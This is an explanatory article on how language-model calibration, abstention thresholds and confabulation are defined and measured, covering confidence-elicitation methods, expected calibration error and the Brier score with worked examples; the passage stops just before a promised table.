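# Calibration, abstention thresholds and confabulation tendency in language models: definitions and measurement

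## Three tendencies behind a wrong answer

Calibration, the abstention threshold and the tendency to confabulate are three measurable features of how a language model responds to factual questions. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The abstention threshold is the confidence level below which the model declines to answer. A model confabulates when it presents a specific claim as known without the knowledge to support it. These tendencies all bear on confident wrong answers, which much of the literature calls "hallucination". Researchers can study all three by asking questions and counting replies.

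### From next-word prediction to an assistant

A language model is a program that computes probabilities for the next piece of a text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Software picks a token, appends it, and repeats the cycle until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

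where p(w₂ | w₁) means the probability of the second word given the first. A setting called temperature governs the picking. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures less probable tokens get a chance, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes its two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model huge amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, until it predicts that text well. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of a sentence that starts "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". A base model may well complete the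 sentence with a date even if that birthday appears nowhere in the training text, because a date normally follows such words.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some replies and penalise others, using human ratings or automatic checks. Either method can teach a model to reply "I don't know", but neither has done so reliably. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong dates when staff asked for Kalai's birthday.

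### Right, wrong or no answer

A test that marks replies only as right or wrong has no category for "I don't know". *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a three-grade scheme that much later work has kept. Its benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer, and a second language model grades every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted, as does advice to look the answer up online. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect, even with an admission of doubt.

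Abstention is the usual word for a reply that gives no answer because the model does not know or is not sure. It does not include refusals on safety grounds, such as refusing to explain how to build a weapon.

Automatic grading seems to work on short replies. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two. Longer replies are harder to grade. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later version of the benchmark, keeps the same grades but lists recurring kinds of reply that were graded inconsistently, such as an approximately right figure for a numeric question. For some replies, it was unclear whether the model had attempted an answer. Kalai and colleagues call the three-way split deliberately simple. It has no separate grade for "I would guess…", so a wrong answer that the model labels as a guess gets the same grade as one it states as fact.

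### Two models with the same knowledge

Two hypothetical models are given the same 100 questions. Model A answers all 100, gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and states 90% confidence every time. Model B answers only 50, gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the rest. If B had to answer every question, it would also get 60 right. By abstaining on 50 questions, it therefore gave up 15 right answers and avoided 35 wrong ones.

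Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, is 60% for A and 45% for B. Yet both models could answer equally many questions correctly, and A makes eight times as many errors. Wei and colleagues also report "correct given attempted", the share of right answers among the questions a model tried, which is 60% for A and 90% for B. Their F-score is the harmonic mean of these two measures. It is 60% for A, since both of its figures are 60%, and 2 × 45 × 90 / (45 + 90) = 60% for B.

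If each wrong answer loses one point, B beats A by 40 points to 20. If each loses nine, B scores 0 and A scores −300. The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, and none of these totals shows that A overstated its confidence by 30 percentage points.

Kalai and colleagues provide something close to this pair. They ran two OpenAI models from 2025, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, first with the questions alone and then with an instruction never to abstain.

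| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, of those attempted | Right, when told never to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (imaginary) | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| B (imaginary) | 45% | 5% | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% | 21.8% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the bare questions, but GPT-5-mini is more accurate when both are instructed never to abstain. The second gap is small but statistically significant, and it means that o4-mini's lead on the bare questions came from more guessing rather than more knowledge. GPT-5-mini still differs from model B, because it skipped almost two thirds of the questions and got most of its attempts wrong.

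*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) compares models to people, whose test scores do not show whether they answered correctly with well-judged confidence or by luck. Counting only errors would be no better. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that a model can reach zero hallucinations by refusing every question on which it is not certain, but it is then practically useless.

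### What a disposition claim asserts

"A overstates its confidence" and "B is cautious" both describe dispositions, which are patterns in what a thing does, or would do, under stated conditions. The standard example is a glass in a cupboard, which is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) separates the stimulus condition (a blow) from the manifestation (breaking).

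The simplest account of such claims is a conditional. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) words it as the claim that a fragile thing is one that would break if struck, but rejects it. A glass in packing material shows one difficulty with the account. The glass would survive if the parcel were struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. Some philosophers conclude that the packing masks a disposition the glass keeps. Others reply that the packed glass has a narrower disposition, to break when struck without packing.

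Prompts can greatly change how often a language model abstains. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered when it received only the questions, and 1.5% when the prompt ruled out abstaining. Much smaller changes of wording matter too. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with a prompt that already offered credit for abstaining. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. A claim about how often a model abstains should therefore specify the questions, prompt and settings. With those conditions stated, the claim can leave open whether an instruction not to abstain removed the model's disposition to abstain or only masked it.

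The conditions also include the sampling settings, such as temperature, and the tools available to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds web access and other components. A system that can look up a birthday is less likely to invent one, so a rate measured on the model alone may not apply to the system.

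Because replies vary, people usually state claims about models as rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Manley and Wasserman with an account that suits this well, on which a thing has a disposition when it would manifest that disposition in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This allows for degrees, so one glass can be more fragile than another, and one model more prone to abstain. Critics object that nobody can say what a proportion of infinitely many possible cases amounts to, or how to weight them. A benchmark avoids the objection by fixing a finite list of questions, but another list may give another rate. Only experiments can show how far the rates hold across prompts and subjects.

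None of this requires a theory of what happens inside the model. People knew that glass was fragile long before anyone could describe its microstructure. Lewis's improved account requires an intrinsic property that helps to cause the response, but a speaker can ascribe the disposition without knowing which property it is. Similarly, whether B abstains on half of these questions doesn't depend on what mechanism produces the abstentions. Whether any awareness accompanies them is a separate question.

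### Changing one tendency at a time

Models A and B show that the three tendencies need not rise and fall together, so one measurement is not enough for all of them. Suppose that an experimenter asks for each model's confidence in a follow-up question after each answer, and that both models have a threshold of 50%. A reports 90% on every question, so it is always above the threshold. B reports 90% on the 50 questions it answers and, when pressed for a best guess, 30% on the 50 it skips. B is then perfectly calibrated, because 45 of its 50 answers at 90% are right and so are 15 of its 50 best guesses at 30%.

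Calibration can change on its own. If retraining makes A report 60% confidence instead of 90%, A is still above the threshold, so it gives the same 100 answers, word for word, inventions included. The gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 30 points to zero, but the user receives the same 40 errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong and the largest possible calibration error if it is always right. They conclude that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination.

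If B's threshold drops from 50% to 20% and nothing else changes, B gives the 50 answers it used to withhold and words each one as a guess. It now gets 60 right and 40 wrong, the same as A. Its confidence in each answer is unchanged, so it is as accurate as before. The 35 new errors are not confabulations, because B presents them as guesses.

B is still well calibrated after the change only because its figures were accurate at both levels. A model whose figures were accurate at only one level could look much better calibrated at one threshold than at another. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) warns that a model that answers only when it is confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone, so comparisons of calibration between models should also report coverage, the share of questions each model answered.

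The original B's five wrong answers might all repeat popular misconceptions that the model absorbed from its training text, or they might all be inventions, like a birthday with no source. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not come from a random guess, since models also reproduce familiar human errors. B has no confabulations in the first case and five in the second, but its grades, abstentions and stated confidence are the same in both. No score computed from those quantities can distinguish the two cases, so measuring confabulation requires finding out where the errors came from.

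These tendencies are harder to separate in real models. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, put 3,000 questions to 14 models at temperature 0 with tools switched off. They chose questions that the models probably lacked the information to answer, about fabricated people and institutions, events after the end of training, very obscure facts, and documents with the crucial value blacked out. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged most often, on 86% of the questions, but scored only 0.58 for calibration on its unhedged answers, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini abstained or hedged on just 28% and had the second-best calibration, 0.63. Across the 14 models, the correlation between how often a model abstained or hedged and its calibration was 0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.67. That interval is too wide to show that the two are independent,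 but the result doesn't justify inferring one from the other. The models' rates and scores are approximate, because the automatic rules that classified the replies agreed only moderately with human coders.

In the same study, however, restraint and the avoidance of flat falsehoods correlated at 0.99, mostly because of arithmetic. The two rates differ only by the share of answers that are unhedged and correct, and on half of the questions no such answer was possible, because the person did not exist or the document did not contain the value. On these questions, a low abstention threshold and a tendency to invent answers produce the same number of false assertions. To tell them apart, researchers need to ask questions that a model can sometimes answer and examine its responses to the ones it cannot.

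## Confidence and the ways of reading it

Researchers use "confidence" to mean a number from 0 to 1 that they treat as a model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. No part of a language model is defined as its confidence, so researchers must measure it indirectly. Some methods use the probabilities the model already computes, some ask the model an extra question, and some use only its ordinary replies. These methods often give very different numbers for the same answer.

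### Six methods

Token probability is the probability the model gives to the words of its answer. Suppose the prompt is this:

> Which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup? Reply with the name only.

Suppose also that "Wout Weghorst" comes out as three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The product is 0.405. Long answers get low products just because they are long, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead:

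token confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here that is the cube root of 0.405, or about 0.74. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so that letter's probability can serve directly as the confidence.

This number measures how likely a wording is, which can differ from how likely the claim is to be true. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question, but the model splits probability between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues raised this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and introduced two methods that avoid it, P(True) and P(IK).

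P(True) takes two steps. The model answers, and then a new prompt puts the answer up for judgement:

> Question: Which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup?
> Proposed answer: Wout Weghorst
> Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False
> The proposed answer is:

The researcher reads off the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" as the next token and divides the first by their sum. If (A) gets 0.6 and (B) gets 0.2, P(True) is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. With no worked examples in the prompt, Kadavath and colleagues found that the values were mostly near 0.5 and matched accuracy poorly. Adding examples helped, and so did showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them.

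P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is an estimate, made from the question alone, of the probability that the model will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict the label at the question's last token. This worked well on new trivia questions, but a version trained only on trivia gave uniformly low scores on a story-completion test.

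Verbal confidence is what the model writes when the prompt asks for it:

> Which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup? Give a name, then a number from 0 to 100 for how sure you are.

A reply of "Wout Weghorst, 85" is read as a confidence of 0.85. The prompt can also offer labels for the model to choose from. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used ten, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Some replies contain no usable confidence figure, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) counts these separately from replies with a badly chosen figure.

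Sample agreement measures confidence without asking the model how confident it is. The experimenter runs the name-only prompt ten times at a temperature above 0, and if seven replies name Weghorst, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. A person or program has to decide which replies mean the same thing. (Semantic entropy, a related measure, captures how widely the replies spread over different meanings.) If a model repeats the same misconception in every run, its measured confidence in that misconception is 1.

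Finally, a model may hedge without being asked, as in "It was probably Wout Weghorst." The researcher then has to turn "probably" into a number, and people disagree on how to do that. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites surveys in which readers of "possible" split into two groups, one placing it near 0% and the other near 50%. The ten labels above avoid some of this trouble because the prompt defines them.

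| Method | What the researcher records | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" for a proposed answer | Token probabilities |
| P(IK) | Output of a trained add-on, before any answer | The model's internal states |
| Verbal confidence | A number or label that the model writes | Text only |
| Sample agreement | Share of repeated answers that match | Text only, over many runs |
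| Hedging words | Words such as "probably" in the reply | Text only, plus a conversion to numbers |

### What later work changed

Kadavath and colleagues worked at Anthropic, had full access to their models, and mostly studied base models. Most people now use chat assistants, and many of these return only text to outside researchers. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) had to compare stated and token-based confidence on the older GPT-4o mini because GPT-5 mini does not expose its token probabilities. For such models, verbal confidence is often the remaining option that needs the least compute.

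P(IK) has become simpler to build. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier (a probe) on the model's internal states instead of retraining the whole model. They compared ten methods on 11 models, and P(IK) had the best average rank over all their measures. But P(IK) is based only on the question, so it is the same whether the model goes on to name Weghorst or van Dijk. The paper also measured how much confidence changes when an answer's meaning changes. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, P(IK) scored 0.00 on this measure. Verbal confidence scored only 0.07, although it is supposed to be about the answer, and P(True) scored 0.25.

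P(IK) may also reflect how hard a question is in general, rather than what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues warned of this in 2022, though they found that models predicted their own success somewhat better than another model's. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) strengthen the concern in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They trained probes on small Qwen models to predict, before any answer, whether sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe at the earliest layer where it was informative did no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question. Probes at deeper layers scored higher, so the internal states may still add information.

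### Whose answer is it?

The models of 2022 had no explicit way to tell their own text from somebody else's. Chat models do, because the chat format marks each passage as the user's or the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested how this mark affects confidence. They placed the same answer in the assistant's turn or the user's turn and measured confidence with three methods: P(True), a percentage, and seven labels from "very low" to "very high". With every method, average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The table gives the rise in percentage points.

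| Questions and models | P(True) | Percentage | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions), six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), six open models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), six open models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

No method is consistently the least affected, and models vary widely around the averages. With the percentage question on MMLU, the rise was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B.

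On MMLU, the experimenters put each of the four options into the assistant's turn, one at a time, so the models had not chosen most of the answers attributed to them. Being labelled as the author was therefore enough to raise confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident. Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and to between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn. Part of the effect could come from wording, since the percentage prompt said "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

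The content of an answer matters too. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave models wrong answers to rate without saying who had written them. On average, the models' stated confidence was 0.044 higher for their own wrong answers than for another model's wrong answers to the same questions. This difference is much smaller than most of those in the table, and it may simply mean that a model still finds plausible what it found plausible before.

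### The scale on which the model answers

Models asked for a number from 0 to 100 use few of the 101 possible values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and was right on 85% of those questions. Smaller models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models of 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

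Dai and Wang then changed the scale and converted every report to the range from 0 to 1:

confidence = (report − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The main measure was a ratio that is 0 when confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 when it carries as much as expected from the model's performance on the task. A scale from 0 to 20 gave the best ratio for every model, though the gains over 0 to 100 were modest, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 60 to 100 lowered it for all six models, to 0.69 for GPT-5.2. The models kept reporting values near the top of the scale instead of spreading them over the new range. A habitual report of 95 counts as 0.95 on the 0 to 100 scale and as (95 − 60) / 40 = 0.875 on the 60 to 100 scale, with no change in the model's knowledge.

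Models still tended to report round numbers when given unusual ranges. When asked for a number from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 wrote a multiple of five 77% of the time. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's reports fell clearly outside the range.

Zong and colleagues found much less sensitivity to scale. They asked GPT-4o mini for confidence on scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100, and as a percentage, and the mean squared error of its reports stayed between 0.34 and 0.36. They tested one older model on one set of questions and used a different measure of quality, so the two results can both be right. The choice among ordinary scales seems to matter a little, but an unusual scale can make the reports considerably worse.

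### How far the numbers disagree

Zong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, again for GPT-4o mini, on 14,267 PopQA questions. The correlation was about 0.54, so each measure accounts for about 29% of the variation in the other, and it barely changed when they reworded the prompt. The two measures had almost the same average error but often differed on individual questions.

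The confidence levels can differ even more. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, mean verbal confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token confidence on the same questions.

Even two ways of asking a model for its confidence may not agree. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen models, with at most 7 billion parameters, for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing. They announced in advance that they would expect rank correlations of at least 0.60 if the formats measured one stable thing, but they found 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices. In the choice format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0, so answering had a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. Yet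 the models passed 27% of the time on questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

Token confidence also depends on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang took answers that five open models had already given and changed only that text. Average token confidence was 0.732 after the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability, and 0.149 after a bare question. A likely reason is that chat models tend to open with a full sentence when they get a bare question, so a two-word answer is improbable there even if the model would give the same name. The ranking of the answers by token confidence changed too. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the preceding text reversed which signal, stated or token confidence, better separated right answers from wrong ones.

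### Is one of them the real confidence?

Rank correlations near zero between these methods count against the idea that the model has a single underlying degree of confidence, which they all measure badly. Rank correlation depends only on order, so differences in scale don't affect it. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers, for example, show different numbers but put a set of days in the same order.

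These results don't settle the question, though. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, 87% of the confidence reports on a scale of 0 to 100 were 90 or higher, which leaves little difference in rank to compare, and a crude measure can correlate poorly with a good one. GPT-4o mini's correlation of 0.54 suggests that its two signals have something in common. The Qwen models' internal probes also correlated moderately with sample agreement in most tests, while verbal confidence was almost unrelated to either.

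*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides better evidence by removing from verbal confidence everything that token confidence could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer, but it barely predicted whether the answer was right. If verbal confidence were token confidence plus noise, the remainder should have predicted nothing. Verbal confidence therefore seems to contain something that token confidence lacks, and it isn't knowledge of the facts.

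A stated confidence of "95" comes from token probabilities, those of its digits. This weakens the case for treating an answer's token probability as the model's real confidence because the model computes it and does not merely report it. An answer also has a different token probability for each text that might come before it, and Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral.

Another option is to treat whichever number best predicts correctness as the model's real confidence. But none of the ten methods Xia and colleagues tested was best on every measure, so the choice would change with the dataset and the purpose. A deeper problem is that the number may not come from the model at all. One of the ten methods trains a separate model to predict whether the answers are right. On PopQA, it gave the right answer a higher score than the wrong one in about 78% of comparisons, against 66% for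 verbal confidence. That score is useful, but few people would say it is how confident the first model really is.

It is simpler to treat each method as defining a separate disposition, with the number describing what the model does under that method's conditions. A model can be disposed to write 95 when asked for a confidence figure and also to change its answer in four runs out of ten. These two facts are compatible, just as a glass can break when struck and hold up under steady pressure.

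"GPT-5.2 is 95% confident" is an incomplete claim because it omits how the confidence was measured. A complete claim would be that GPT-5.2, asked at temperature 0 to give its confidence as an integer from 0 to 100, wrote 95 on 42% of Dai and Wang's questions. For token confidence, Kim and Kang ask researchers to report not only the name of the method but also the full prompt before the answer, where the answer starts, how they combined the token probabilities, and what they counted as correct.

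## Calibration

The standard definition of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a forecaster who states a probability of rain every day. Take all the days on which he said 30% and count the wet ones. If their share approaches 30% in the long run, and the same holds for every other figure he uses, he is well calibrated. For a language model, with answers in place of days, the condition is:

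P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every value c that the model uses

Calibration is a property of groups of forecasts or answers. A single forecast of 30% cannot be well or badly calibrated, because it either rains or it doesn't, and Dawid saw no need to suppose that each day has a "true" probability of rain. Likewise, the single answer "Wout Weghorst", given with 85% confidence, is right, but only a set of answers given at that confidence can be right 85% of the time.

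Kalai and colleagues compare Dawid's condition with two weaker ones. The weakest requires only that the average forecast match the overall share of wet days. A slightly stricter one requires the same match on days when the forecast was above some threshold. Dawid also considered a stricter test, which compares forecasts with outcomes only on days selected by any rule that uses information available beforehand, such as "days after rain". A forecaster can be calibrated over the whole year and still fail this test. Similarly, a model can be calibrated over a mixture of subjects while being overconfident in law and underconfident in chemistry.

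### A worked example

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and uses only three confidence figures.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.11 |

A reliability diagram plots these groups, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Under perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the points are (0.9, 0.8), (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The first two lie below the diagonal because confidence exceeds accuracy, and the third lies on it. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) contains an early version in the form of a table of 85 rain forecasts. Rain became more frequent as the forecast probability rose, but it rained after only half of the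 forecasts between 80% and 100%. Brier added that a reader also needs to know how often the forecaster used each category, which the points do not show.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. In the example, it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.11.

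The signed gap is an even simpler measure: mean confidence minus accuracy, here 0.76 − 0.65 = 0.11. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The signed gap equals the ECE here only because none of the three groups is underconfident. Suppose a model gave half its answers at 0.9 confidence and got 80% of them right, and gave the other half at 0.6 and got 70% right. Its signed gap would be zero, since its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, but its ECE would be 0.1.

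### The Brier score and honest reporting

The Brier score skips the groups and compares each confidence figure with what happened to that answer:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. In the first group of the example, each of the 40 right answers adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each of the 10 wrong ones adds 0.9² = 0.81, which makes 8.5 in all. The second group adds 15 × 0.09 + 15 × 0.49 = 8.7, and the third adds 20 × 0.25 = 5. The total is 22.2, and the score is 0.222. (Brier's original formula also counted the error on "no rain", so its values are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

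Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. To see why this one works, suppose that the probability of a right answer is q and the model reports p. The penalty is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² otherwise, so on average it is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. If q is 0.7, a report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, a report of 0.9 has 0.25, and a report of 1 has 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule "proper" if no report does better on average than the true probability, and "strictly proper" if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. The plain distance between confidence and outcome, without squaring, is not proper.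 With q at 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1 has only 0.30, so exaggerating confidence lowers the expected penalty.

It makes more sense to read q as the share of right answers among questions the model cannot distinguish from this one. It can't be the share of the model's runs on this question that come out right, because a model at temperature 0 gives the same answer every time.

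### Perfect calibration without information

ECE is not strictly proper. Suppose a second model gives the same 100 answers but reports 0.65 every time. Its answers form one group, with confidence and accuracy both 0.65, so its ECE is 0, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Dawid made the same point about a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated by forecasting the long-run frequency of rain every day.

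The Brier score does register the difference. For the constant model it is 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² = 0.2275, slightly worse than the first model's 0.222. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where the two scores come from:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

| Term | Formula | First model | Always 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Σ (nₖ / N) × (confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ)² | 0.0170 | 0 |
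| Resolution | Σ (nₖ / N) × (accuracyₖ − overall accuracy)² | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy) | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| Brier score | | 0.2220 | 0.2275 |

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when the model's confidence figures separate answers with different accuracy. (AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, looks at this separation without regard to the level of the figures.)

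Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives the terms a more practical meaning. If each figure is replaced with the accuracy of its group, so that 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.7 becomes 0.5, the Brier score falls from 0.222 to 0.205. This improvement of 0.017 is the reliability term. Resolution is the improvement of the corrected figures over the constant forecast, 0.2275 − 0.205 = 0.0225. The first model's figures contained useful information, but miscalibration cancelled about three quarters of its value.

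The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. A miscalibrated model with good resolution is therefore often more useful than a calibrated one with none, if there is data to correct it. The example makes the correction look somewhat better than it is, because it uses the same 100 answers to find and test it. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that estimates of this kind overstate how good the corrected forecasts would be.

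The uncertainty term can differ between two language models that answer the same questions. Two weather forecasters in Denver have the same uncertainty term because they face the same rain, but a language model forecasts whether its own answer is right, so its term depends on its accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than 0.222, although its reported confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over the same set of cases. Two models given the same questions do not quite meet that condition, because each is forecasting the correctness of different answers. A better Brier score may therefore only mean that a model knows more.

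### Bins, sample size and the choice of questions

The model in the worked example used only three confidence figures, so there was no need to decide how to group its answers. Token probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so researchers sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin.

Wide bins can hide errors. The model with half its answers at 0.9 and half at 0.6 has an ECE of 0.1, but a single bin from 0.5 to 1 would reduce it to 0, because the overconfidence at 0.9 cancels the underconfidence at 0.6. Merging bins can never raise ECE. Narrow bins can inflate ECE, because each contains few answers and chance differences look like miscalibration. If a model is right 80% of the time at confidence 0.8, the average measured gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.13 in a bin of five answers and about 0.014 in a bin of 500.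 ECE counts every gap as positive, so these chance errors don't cancel out.

Verbal confidence clusters on a few values, so its ECE can depend on the number of bins. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2 on exam questions differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins. Reports of 95 and 100 typically share a bin when there are ten but not when there are twenty.

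Researchers have tried several ways of choosing the bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses bins with equal numbers of answers and sets the number of bins from the sample size, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which adds bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) compares 10 bins, 15 bins and a number equal to the cube root of the sample size. These schemes are all reasonable, but ECEs computed with different schemes are not comparable.

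The Brier score can be calculated without bins, but splitting it into its three parts requires them if confidence varies continuously. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, studied 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With only a few bins, the three parts added up to as much as 25% more than the true score of 0.19, because the calculation left out differences between forecasts in the same bin. If a model writes only a handful of different confidence figures, grouping its answers by exact figure avoids the problem.

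ECE depends on the question set under any binning scheme. A model that always reports 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.02 on questions where it is right 93% of the time, and 0.35 on questions where it is right 60% of the time. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE on sets with high accuracy.

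### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested how calibration changes with difficulty. They gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and preregistered their main analyses. For most sets, they asked the models for brief reasoning, an answer and a probability from 0 to 1, or a probability for every option on multiple-choice questions. In HaluEval, the models instead rated answers supplied by the experimenters, about half of them deliberately false. The table shows the published results averaged over the 11 models.

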